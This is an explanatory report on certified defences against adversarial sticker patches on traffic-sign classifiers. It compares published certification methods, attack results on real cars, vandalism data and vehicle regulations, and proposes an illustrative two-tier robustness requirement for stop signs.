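*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* applied this defence to German traffic signs, using the same 36 blanking masks and a patch that covered 2.4% of the picture. The study tested a small network on pictures of 32 by 32 pixels and ResNet-50, a larger, widely used network, on pictures of 128 by 128 pixels. It enlarged the patch and masks to match the larger pictures. All figures are percentages of the same 2,000 test pictures.

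| Classifier and training | Clean, no defence | Clean, defended | Certified | Patched, no defence | Patched, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, normal | 97.9 | 93.8 | 1.7 | 76.1 | 72.8 |
| Small network, mask-aware | 97.3 | 93.2 | 53.5 | 70.0 | 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, normal | 99.2 | 96.1 | 4.8 | 76.6 | 74.6 |
| ResNet-50, mask-aware | 97.9 | 93.7 | 60.0 | 80.7 | 85.7 |

With normal training, the defence certified almost nothing and made accuracy on patched signs slightly worse, because the legend is in the centre of the picture. A blanking mask at the edge made the small network wrong about 3% of the time, but each of the four masks in the centre made it wrong 50% to 59% of the time. One wrong answer among the 666 is enough to lose the guarantee, so those four masks affected nearly every picture. Speed limits of 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and the defence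 certified none of the 651 speed limit signs in the test.

Mask-aware training shows the classifier the kind of pictures it will receive in the defence. The program blanks two squares in every training picture, both chosen from the set the defence uses. Half of the time, it picks one of them from the 16 squares nearest the centre. The two masks always leave at least 82% of the picture visible, and often part of a digit, so the classifier can learn to use what remains. The defence and the proof stay the same.

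The study doesn't break down the certified 53.5% and 60.0% by sign type, so it is unclear how many speed limit signs they include. A stop sign should be easier to certify than most, because its outline and colour remain visible around a blanked centre. But a classifier that learns to recognise signs without the legend may also be easier to fool with a false sign. Ma and colleagues instead recommended giving more weight to the text.

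With mask-aware training, ResNet-50 had a certified guarantee for 60.0% of the pictures and misread 14.3% when they were patched. The other 25.7% remain undecided, because this attack failed on them but another might succeed. The attack was fairly weak, with 100 steps at one random position and patches designed on the undefended classifier.

All the patches were digital, and the guarantee covers a smaller area for a printed sticker. On a 30-inch stop sign that fills the picture, the digital patch covers about 22 square inches, but a real sticker won't line up with the pixels. A sticker exactly five pixels wide will usually touch six pixels in each direction, so the proof covers every position only for stickers up to four pixels wide. That is 3.75 inches, or 14 square inches in area, and blur at the sticker's edges reduces it further. A manufacturer can allow for this by certifying against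 a patch one or two pixels wider than the limit. In the ImageNet tests, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell only gradually as the assumed patch size grew beyond the actual size, and its accuracy on clean photographs barely changed.

### What a second sticker costs

The defence may need two blanking masks to hide two stickers. Each pair of blanking masks then replaces a single one in the earlier test, so a certificate requires the correct answer for every combination of two pairs, or four blanking masks. *PatchCleanser* extends this rule to K patches, for which the tester checks every combination of 2K blanking masks.

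The number of ways to choose four blanking masks from 36, allowing repeats, is:

39 × 38 × 37 × 36 ÷ 24 = 82,251

Some of these choices produce the same picture. Choosing A twice with B and C blanks the same squares as choosing B twice with A and C. Counting each blanked picture once gives 36 + 630 + 7,140 + 58,905 = 66,711 pictures. One sticker requires 666, also without duplicates, so a second sticker makes the check about 100 times as long.

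| Stickers | Blanking masks per combination | Different blanked pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 666 |
| 2 | 4 | 66,711 |
| 3 | 6 | 2.4 million |
| 4 | 8 | 41 million |

The loss of visible area is a more serious obstacle than the computing time. For the 5-by-5-pixel patch, each blanking mask hides a square about 8.4 inches wide on a 30-inch stop sign. Four masks can hide 38% of the sign's face, and the classifier has to identify the sign correctly in every arrangement, even when three of the masks cover most of the word STOP.

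In PatchCleanser's tests, replacing one patch of 2% with two of 1% each reduced certified accuracy from 95.6% to 89.2% on an easy set of photographs with only ten types of object, and from 91.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. The traffic-sign study did not test two patches. It certified at most 60% of signs with two blanking masks, so the figure with the four masks needed for two patches would probably be much lower.

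### Newer methods

#### A warning instead of the right answer

*Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a method with a weaker guarantee that is easier to obtain. It guarantees that the system either reads the sign correctly or issues a warning. HiCert needs only one round of blanking. It warns when any blanked picture is classified differently from the full picture, or when the classifier's confidence in any blanked picture is below a set threshold.

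One example is a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 when certain squares of the image are blanked out. Earlier warning methods can't certify this sign, because an attacker can put a sticker on one of those squares that makes the classifier read 100 in every version of the image, blanked or not, leaving no disagreement to detect. HiCert certifies the clean sign if the classifier's confidence is below a threshold whenever it reads 100, for example 0.6 against a threshold of 0.8. Blanking out the sticker then gives the same low-confidence answer, whatever the sticker's pattern, and the system issues a warning.

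For a patch covering 2% of the picture, HiCert reduced the gap between clean accuracy and certified accuracy on ImageNet to 0.1 points, from 9.1 with the best earlier method. The number of false alarms also matters, because with the threshold at 1, HiCert would certify every picture but also warn about every picture.

Zhou's team also attacked pictures that a simpler warning method could not certify. A patch 32 pixels wide avoided a warning on almost all of those from ImageNet and more than a quarter of those showing German traffic signs. A missing certificate therefore often reflects a real weakness, though less often for signs. A car also has to respond sensibly to a warning, because an attacker who can't change the system's answer may still be able to trigger a warning every time a car approaches the sign.

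#### One round of blanking

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) avoids the second round by hiding every possible patch position several times, with six blanking masks in the main tests. If the answers disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the most common one. The number of pictures to classify then grows in proportion to the number of blanking masks instead of its square.

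The reported certified accuracy on ImageNet is 75.5% for a patch covering 2% of the picture, against 62.1% for PatchCleanser. On CIFAR-10, it is 96.4% against 89.1% for a patch covering 2.4%. Most of the tests used patches covering 0.4% to 3% of the picture, though one series on ImageNet went up to about a third. But the published proofs show only that the blanking masks hide every patch often enough, not that the voting rule always returns the correct label. In theory, a sticker could defeat the rule by making exactly six of 60 blanked pictures of a stop sign read "speed limit 45". The rule would then return "speed limit 45", even if the other 54 still read "stop". Unless a further proof excludes this case, a tester should not treat these accuracy figures as guaranteed.

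#### Certificates on the road

A PatchCleanser certificate requires a clean, labelled picture, which a tester has but a moving car does not. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that can issue a certificate for a picture that may already contain a patch. If the first answers disagree, the system looks for a blanking mask that gives an answer which stays the same when up to three more masks are added. It then returns that answer with a certificate. The certificate means that the patch did not change the answer, but the answer can still be wrong if the classifier would have misread the clean sign.

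The team attacked 500 ImageNet photographs. Of the photographs that the patch caused the undefended classifier to mislabel, MRCert correctly labeled and certified 35.1% when the patch was 16 pixels wide and 24.8% when it was 32. PatchCURE, the earlier method used for comparison, certified none of them. The two patch sizes cover 0.5% and 2% of a 224-by-224-pixel photograph.

To guarantee such certificates in advance from the clean photograph, the classifier must give the right answer under every combination of four blanking masks. Zhou and colleagues note that a PatchCleanser-style defence must meet the same condition for two patches, so their results also show how hard it is to certify against two patches. On ImageNet, 38.7% of photographs met the condition for 16-pixel patches and 15.6% for 32-pixel patches. Certifying all 50,000 photographs took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4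 seconds each. Stopping the check of a photograph at the first wrong answer helps to keep the time down.

### How far the proofs are from the attacks

The next table shows how large each patch would be on a 30-inch stop sign that fills the picture. The ImageNet results come from general photographs with 1,000 possible labels, so their certified accuracy doesn't carry over to signs.

| Patch in the proof | Area on the stop sign | Share of the face | Certified accuracy |
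|---|---|---|---|
| One, traffic signs, mask-aware training | 22 sq in | 2.9% | 53.5% to 60.0% |
| One of 32 × 32 pixels, ImageNet | 18 sq in | 2.5% | 62.1% |
| One of 64 × 64 pixels, ImageNet | 73 sq in | 9.8% | 46.1% |
| One of 112 × 112 pixels, ImageNet | 225 sq in | 30% | 20.5% |
| Two of 32 × 32 pixels, ImageNet | 37 sq in in total | 4.9% | 15.6% |

Zhou and colleagues report that neither of the two earlier methods they compared certified any pictures against two patches of 48 by 48 pixels, which would cover 83 square inches of the sign in total. In *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) certified up to 57.3% of pictures against one patch 96 pixels wide, which covers 18% of the picture. However, they guarantee only that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few answers, while a car has to act on a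 single answer.

Attacks sized for real signs use much larger stickers than the 22-square-inch patch in the traffic-sign proof. The smallest patch in REAP measures 100 square inches, and the stickers that Feng and colleagues tested outdoors covered roughly 75 and 90 square inches. Part of the difference from REAP arises because REAP assumes a larger sign, a 36-inch stop sign. On that sign, the patch in the proof would cover 32 square inches, about a third of the area of REAP's smallest patch.

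More computing time alone would not extend the traffic-sign proof to a sticker of 75 square inches, because the blanking masks would hide too much of some signs. On a 32-by-32-pixel picture, that sticker is just over 9 pixels wide, so the proof would have to allow for a patch of at least 10 by 10. With a grid of 36 masks, each would then be 13 pixels wide, or about 12 inches on the sign. Two of them side by side would hide nearly all of the word STOP. The classifier could still recognise the octagon, but however it was trained, it could not tell two round speed limit signs apart with their numbers hidden.

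A limit on placement could make a proof easier, because the blanking masks have to hide only the positions that the limit allows. If stickers may go only in one rectangle below the word STOP, a single blanking mask over that rectangle hides them all and leaves the rest of the sign readable. The proof would not cover stickers anywhere else, and it would require the system to locate the sign accurately enough to blank the right area. All the masking studies described above let the patch go anywhere in the picture, so they don't show how much certified accuracy a placement limit would recover.

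The proofs in the table also cover only the classifier. In a two-stage system, the detector runs first, and the sticker can affect it too. If the detector misses the sign, the classifier receives no picture. If the sticker shifts the detector's box by a few pixels, every pixel of the cropped picture can change. The proof then no longer applies, because it assumes that everything outside the patch stays the same.

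## Choose the values and write the requirement

The test methods work with any set of limits, so someone has to choose the numbers. A limit such as 75 square inches could be based on what people can still read, what attackers have achieved, or what stickers and graffiti on real signs look like.

### What people can still read

The admissible set is meant to contain stickers that leave a sign readable, so one way to set the limits is to test people. Hu, Salay and colleagues (2022), in *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System*, worked out such a method for image recognition. Their rule is that a change to a picture should not affect the system's answer if it doesn't affect people's answers. They applied it to eight kinds of change, including blur, frost and brightness, and to one task, recognising cars:

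1. They made 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures for each kind of change, from barely visible to severe.
2. About 2,000 people took part. They saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose "car" or "not car", with five people judging each picture.
3. A formula scored the visible damage to each picture from 0 to 1. The team found the score at which people's accuracy fell significantly below their accuracy on the originals.
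4. They tested image classifiers on changes up to that score. A classifier passed if they could show, with 95% confidence, that its accuracy was no lower than on the originals.

In the last step, the classifier passes only if the evidence shows that it meets the requirement. Adding noise lowered ResNet-50's measured accuracy by only 0.45 percentage points, but because of uncertainty in that figure, the true drop could be almost 1.5 points, so the network did not pass.

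People tolerated some kinds of change much better than others. Their accuracy held until the damage score reached 0.98 for blur, but only 0.48 for shifted colours. For frost, the limit was 0.84 on ordinary photographs and 0.61 on very small ones. A limit for stickers on signs therefore needs its own experiment. The damage formula would also need revising, because it assumes that a change weakens the picture or adds noise, whereas a sticker replaces part of it.

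For the 30-inch stop sign, the experimenter could use the area and position of the sticker instead of the damage score. Drivers would see a sign for a second or two and say what it tells them to do. The pictures should include yield and "do not enter" signs, so that nobody can score well by answering "stop" every time.

A cut-off defined as a "significant" fall in accuracy depends on the number of answers. Suppose people read clean signs correctly 98% of the time and signs with a certain sticker 94% of the time. With 50 answers per condition, 47 would be correct for the stickered sign. If the sticker had no effect, a score of 47 or lower would still occur about 8% of the time, so the drop would not count as significant. The same percentage drop would clearly be significant with 500 answers. A small study therefore makes people look more tolerant of stickers than they are, and the system then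 has to withstand larger ones. A fixed cut-off, such as a loss of 2 percentage points, avoids this.

Legibility is more useful for choosing the mask than for choosing the area limit. A 75-square-inch sticker in the middle of the word STOP covers nearly a third of the 24 by 10 inch box around the letters, while the same sticker below the word leaves every letter visible. People would probably tolerate much more than 75 square inches on the red field, so legibility justifies keeping the legend clear but doesn't justify a 10% limit.

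### What attackers have shown

Published attacks show the patch sizes at which some system has failed. On 30-inch stop signs, the stickers that Feng's team tested outdoors covered about 10% and 12% of the face. The bars that MohajerAnsari's team used on a speed limit sign covered 19%, and McAfee's tape covered about 0.2%. A limit well below 10% would leave out most of the optimised stickers that have worked on real signs.

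However, these sizes mostly reflect what the researchers chose to try, and a better search could find smaller stickers that work. A manufacturer could also misuse this justification to propose a limit it already knows its own system will pass. For example, if the system first fails at 60 square inches, the manufacturer could propose a limit of 50.

The attacks also worked mainly on research models. The best evidence on commercial systems comes from Wang and colleagues, who tested four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, so there were five functions to attack. The team tried six stickers on each function, from three published methods and two substitute models, and drove past each sticker three times.

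| Car and function | Stickers tried | Stickers that worked | Does the car store the sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1, stop sign | 6 | 0 | No |
| C2, stop sign | 6 | 2 | Yes |
| C2, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C3, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |
| C4, speed limit | 6 | 0 | Yes |

So 28 of the 30 combinations had no effect, which gives the 6.67% success rate mentioned earlier. The gap between that rate and the 51.6% in the original papers doesn't seem to come from poor copies of the attacks. On the models the attacks were designed for, the team's versions succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time, compared with 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8% in the papers. The third method, by Jia's team, had fooled an unnamed commercial car in that team's own tests but did not work on any of these four.

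Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory for signs, which makes hiding attacks harder, is a major reason for the low success rate. But memory alone can't explain the stop-sign results, because all six stickers failed against C1, which doesn't store signs, and both successes were against C2, which does. The stickers may have transferred badly to most of these cars' networks.

With only three runs each, the individual results are also uncertain. A sticker that fails in all three runs could still have a success rate as high as 63%, and one that works in all three could have a rate as low as 37%.

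#### Why this matters more for cars than for models

A requirement for a whole car can give credit for anything that helps the car detect the sign, including memory, a map or a second camera. A requirement for a model covers only how the network reads images. The 6.67% is a result for whole cars, and nobody can convert it into a failure rate for the networks inside them. Each network might still fail in most frames against a sticker designed for it, while the car stores the sign after one good frame.

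The two requirements therefore suit different buyers and regulators. A supplier may sell one network to several carmakers, only some of which add a memory, so it needs to know how the network performs without one. An authority that approves cars mainly needs to know whether the car registers the stop sign in time.

"In time" needs a definition, because Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a failure if the car displayed the stop sign at any point before passing it. They drove at 5 mph. A car braking at 3 metres per second squared stops in less than a metre from that speed, but needs 21 metres from 25 mph and 41 metres from 35 mph. A sticker that delays detection until the car is 10 metres away would count as a failed attack by their measure, but at 25 mph the car would have to brake hard or run the stop sign.

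### What happens to real signs

Road agencies' counts of vandalised signs show that altered signs are common. *Prediction of Traffic Sign Vandalism That Obstructs Critical Messages to Drivers* (Khalilikhah and Heaslip, 2017) used a 2012 survey of more than 97,000 signs on state roads in Utah. A vehicle photographed the signs at freeway speed, and an operator looked for damage in the pictures. Almost 7% of the signs were damaged. Vandals had damaged about 1.5% of all signs, with damage that included stickers, paint, graffiti, dents and gunshots. They had damaged 33 of the 1,937 red signs, or 1.7%.

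Vandals had damaged 2.5% of signs mounted 5 to 7 feet above the road but only 0.1% of those above 10 feet. They had damaged rural signs at more than twice the rate of urban ones. The survey covered state routes and interstates, so its figures may not apply to stop signs on city streets.

Iowa's figure is much higher. According to Iowa State University's *How Many Bullet Holes Does It Take to Kill a Sign?* (2019), vandals damage one in ten of the state's signs each year. The Iowa figure is a yearly total, while the Utah survey counted the damage visible at one time. The Iowa figure also includes stolen, bent and knocked-down signs. A companion sheet from Iowa State University (2019) lists broken or knocked-down signs as the most common type, followed by stolen signs and then signs with gunshot damage, which make up about 11%.

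These counts support testing for altered signs, but setting a size limit requires knowing how much area each sticker covers. A road agency could measure this from photographs by converting each sticker's corners to sign coordinates. It could then set the limit high enough to include 95% of the stickered signs it found.

The Utah survey suggests how large such a study would have to be. It found 32 vandalised stop and yield signs. Even if all 32 had carried stickers, there would be a 19% chance that none of them was in the top 5% for covered area. A sample of 59 stickered signs would reduce that chance to 5%. If 1.7% of red signs are vandalised, the agency would have to photograph about 3,500 to find 59 vandalised ones, and more to find 59 with stickers.

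Real stickers also differ from optimised ones because people put them up without trying to fool a camera. In *Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Gao imitated this by digitally placing two patches at random positions on each sign in 600 pictures. Gao resized each patch to one sixteenth of a box around the sign. Of the detector's 732 results, 147 (20%) were wrong. It missed 91 signs, put 28 in the wrong category and reported 28 where there were none.

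This result comes from one research detector, but it suggests that a test should include ordinary stickers. A test with random stickers estimates how often everyday damage causes errors, while a search looks for the worst an attacker could do.

### What current rules require

Neither the EU's speed-assistance regulation nor the UN's cybersecurity regulation for cars gives a maximum sticker size.

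*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* covers systems that tell drivers the speed limit and either warn them or slow the car when they exceed it. In real-world driving, the system must determine the correct limit for at least 90% of the total distance and at least 80% of the distance on each of three types of road. These requirements don't apply to signs that are partly covered or have significant damage, including vandalism, that materially affects how they look. A system can therefore meet the regulation even if it misreads every sign that has a sticker on it.

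The regulation's introduction says that signs may be vandalised or manipulated, and leaves the responsibility with the driver. It also says that visible numerical signs should take precedence over other information in the car. This makes it harder to use a map to overrule a sign like McAfee's taped 35, although the introduction isn't binding. The regulation doesn't cover stop signs.

UN Regulation No 155 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2025) requires carmakers to assess and manage cybersecurity risks. Its annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, from attacks on company servers to corrupted software updates, but it doesn't list altered road signs. The closest entries are false messages sent to the car, interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, and manipulation of the information a sensor collects. The annex's example of the last is a magnet held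 near a gearbox sensor. That entry is about physical changes to the car's own systems, so it doesn't clearly cover a sticker on a sign, though the sticker arguably manipulates what a camera collects.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to consider "any other relevant risk" and to carry out "appropriate and sufficient testing". A carmaker that considers stickers a relevant risk must therefore test for them, but it chooses which sizes to test. Gao, whose thesis had the support of the Dutch vehicle authority, similarly finds that this regulation, the UN rules on automated lane keeping, the ISO/SAE 21434 cybersecurity standard and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles all fail to adequately address adversarial attacks on perception.

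UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported in June that a UN forum had approved the first global regulations for self-driving cars. The United Nations (2026) sent governments the draft UN regulation on 30 July. It will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object.

According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, these systems must meet at least the standard of "a competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer has to submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough. Meeting a sticker requirement could provide part of that evidence.

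The EU regulation's tests should demand no more than an average driver's ability to understand speed limits, while the UN draft requires an automated system to perform at least as well as a competent and careful driver. If an experiment showed that drivers reliably read a stop sign with a 75-square-inch sticker on it, an automated car would have to read it too under the UN draft.

### How a short requirement goes wrong

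The requirement "The system shall be robust to stickers up to 10%" leaves out what the 10% is a share of. The possible answers differ greatly, as the table shows for a 30-inch stop sign.

| 10% of what? | Largest sticker |
|---|---|
| The sign's width, for each side of a square | 9 sq in |
| The sign's face | 75 sq in |
| The square box around the sign | 90 sq in |
| A cropped picture with a margin of 10% of the sign's width on each side | 130 sq in |
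| The whole camera image, with the sign 100 pixels wide in a frame of 2,048 by 1,536 | 38 times the area of the sign |

The other words are just as open:

- "Stickers" could mean one sticker or several, and the 10% could apply to each or to all of them together.
- "Robust" could mean that the system is right in every frame, in most frames, or once during the approach. It could also mean only that the attacker doesn't get the particular wrong answer they wanted.
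- "The system" could be the classifier, the detector and classifier together, or the whole car.
- The stickers could be plain, designed on another model, or designed with full knowledge of this one.
- They could go anywhere, including over the word STOP, or only in one place that the manufacturer knows in advance.

Even a simple count gives 360 different requirements: five denominators, two ways to count the area, two rules for placement, three kinds of attacker, two ways to score the result and three meanings of "system". A manufacturer could meet the mildest requirement by showing its classifier neatly cropped pictures of a stop sign with a plain 3-inch square in one corner, and a customer who had the strictest in mind would have no grounds to object.

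### An illustrative requirement for the 30-inch stop sign

The requirement below is an example that no authority has adopted. It has two tiers because current proofs cover only small stickers. Tier 1 is a small admissible set for which the manufacturer must prove that its classifier gives the right answer. Tier 2 is a larger set that a tester searches for failures, using the whole car for the final test.

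The origin of the coordinates is the centre of the sign, and x and y are in inches.

| Item | Tier 1: proved | Tier 2: tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 30-inch US stop sign with a face of 746 sq in; the report states its sheeting type and measured colours | Same |
| What has to pass | The classifier, including any defence | The whole car, with the software on sale |
| Total sticker area | 7.6 sq in (1.0% of the face) | 75 sq in (10.1% of the face) |
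| Cap per sticker | 7.6 sq in | 75 sq in |
| Number and shape | One, of any shape that fits in an upright square with 2.75-inch sides | One to four rectangles, at any angle, with no side under 2 inches; pieces less than 1 inch apart count as one, measured by their enclosing rectangle |
| Mask | The whole face | The face except the legend's box (x from −12 to 12, y from −5 to 5) |
| Colours | Any | Any that an ordinary, non-retroreflective surface can show in the scene's light; for printed stickers, within a Delta E 2000 of 5 of a measured chart |
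| Finest detail | No limit | 0.1 inch (2.5 mm) |
| Viewing conditions | Photographs of clean signs taken under Annex V | New approaches drawn at random from Annex V |
| Attacker's access | Unlimited, because the proof covers every pattern | White-box access to the detector, classifier and any defence |
| Search effort | None | Twelve searches, as described below |
| Pass criterion | Proof for at least 1,237 of 2,000 pictures | No failure in 240 approaches, 80 for each of three stickers |

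The areas in square inches are binding, and the percentages let readers check the denominator. A sticker's area includes any blank margin.

Annex V sets out the viewing conditions in a separate document so that testers can reuse them for other signs. For this example, it would specify a straight approach at 25 mph from 60 metres away, with the sign at the normal height and distance from the road. It would also give the share of approaches made by day and the share made at night with dipped headlights. Each approach uses a new combination of place, time and lane position. No map that the car uses may show a stop sign at the test sites, because the car could then pass the test without detecting the sign.

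In tier 2, the car fails an approach if it hasn't recognised the stop sign by the time it is 27 metres away. It also fails if it later loses track of the sign or reads it as a different one before stopping. At 25 mph, 27 metres leaves room for half a second of processing (5.6 metres) followed by gentle braking (21 metres). A failure counts even if the car would also have missed a clean sign.

The tester finds the stickers as follows:

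1. Run a separate search for each number of stickers from one to four, under each of three colour rules: black and white, measured colours, and any colour. This makes twelve searches.
2. Start each search from at least 100 random positions and patterns. Keep doubling the number until the worst result has changed by less than one percentage point over two doublings.
3. Run the same searches on an ordinary classifier that is known to be vulnerable. If they don't fool it in at least 90% of views, repair the search.
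4. Print the two most harmful stickers that meet the colour rule for printing, plus the most harmful plain black arrangement. Use these three on the road.

For each search, the test report should also give the share of views in which the model failed. The requirement doesn't limit that share, but reporting it would reveal a weak network that depends on the car's memory.

#### Where the values come from

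The tier 1 size comes from the published proof for traffic signs, which covers a 5-by-5-pixel patch. If the sign fills a 32-by-32-pixel picture, a 2.75-inch sticker is just under three pixels wide and can touch at most four. This leaves one pixel for blur at the edges. The sticker may go on the legend because it is too small to hide a letter of STOP. The same rule would be wrong for a speed limit sign, where a small mark can turn one digit into another.

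Based on the 1,237 pictures, we can be 95% confident that the proof holds for at least 60% of such pictures. The best published result across all types of sign is also 60%, and a stop sign should be easier than most. The threshold is therefore based on what is achievable today, and up to 40% of pictures could still have no guarantee.

The tier 2 area of 75 square inches has weaker support. It is roughly the area of the smaller set of stickers that worked outdoors for Feng's team, but it excludes the larger set. A sign would probably stay legible with more of it covered, and nobody yet knows how much of a sign ordinary stickers cover. The tester should repeat the searches at 50 and 100 square inches to see whether a small change in the limit would change the result.

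The cap per sticker equals the total so that the attacker can use the whole allowance in one block. The mask keeps the sign legible. The limit on detail is the width on the sign that one pixel of the earlier example's camera covers at 5 metres. This limit is finer than the half-inch limit used before because this test requires the car to keep the sign in view until the car stops.

The number of approaches depends on how much testing is practical. If the car never fails in 80 approaches with each of three stickers, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that every one of the three causes a failure in less than 5% of approaches. These 240 approaches take 20 hours at five minutes each. Lowering the 5% to 1% would take 408 approaches per sticker, or 102 hours in total. Neither claim covers stickers that the searches missed.

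### Meeting the limit without making the car safer

A manufacturer can pass tier 2 by making its car report stop signs more readily. In an invented example, a car drives 10,000 miles and passes 5,000 stop signs, five of which have a harmful sticker. At first, such a sticker hides the sign in 12% of approaches, and the car detects a nonexistent stop sign once every 2,000 miles. The manufacturer then lowers the detector's confidence threshold for reporting a stop sign.

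| Over 10,000 miles | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stop signs missed because of stickers | 0.6 | 0 |
| False stop signs | 5 | 100 |

The car now passes, but it brakes for no reason 95 more times, and another driver may run into it. The requirement therefore also needs a limit on false stop signs, measured with the same software. Training a network to recognise partly hidden signs carries a similar risk.

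Road crews sometimes cover signs to cancel them. The EU speed-assistance regulation mentions "deliberate invalidation during roadworks" as one reason a sign may be covered. A system that learns to read through coverings could obey a sign that a crew has cancelled, so its tests should include cancelled signs that it has to ignore.

The manufacturer might also rely on a map. Annex V prevents this during the test, but a different requirement might allow it, and the car would then do well at every mapped junction. At a temporary stop sign, or one too new to be on the map, the car would depend entirely on its camera, which the test would not have covered.

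Finally, an attacker doesn't have to respect the limits. Someone who learns that cars withstand 75 square inches can use 150, put tape on a digit, or pull a bag over the sign. Passing both tiers would make small stickers less useful to an attacker and would probably reduce errors caused by ordinary stickers. The safety gain would depend on how often small stickers cause cars to miss signs, which the vandalism surveys did not measure.
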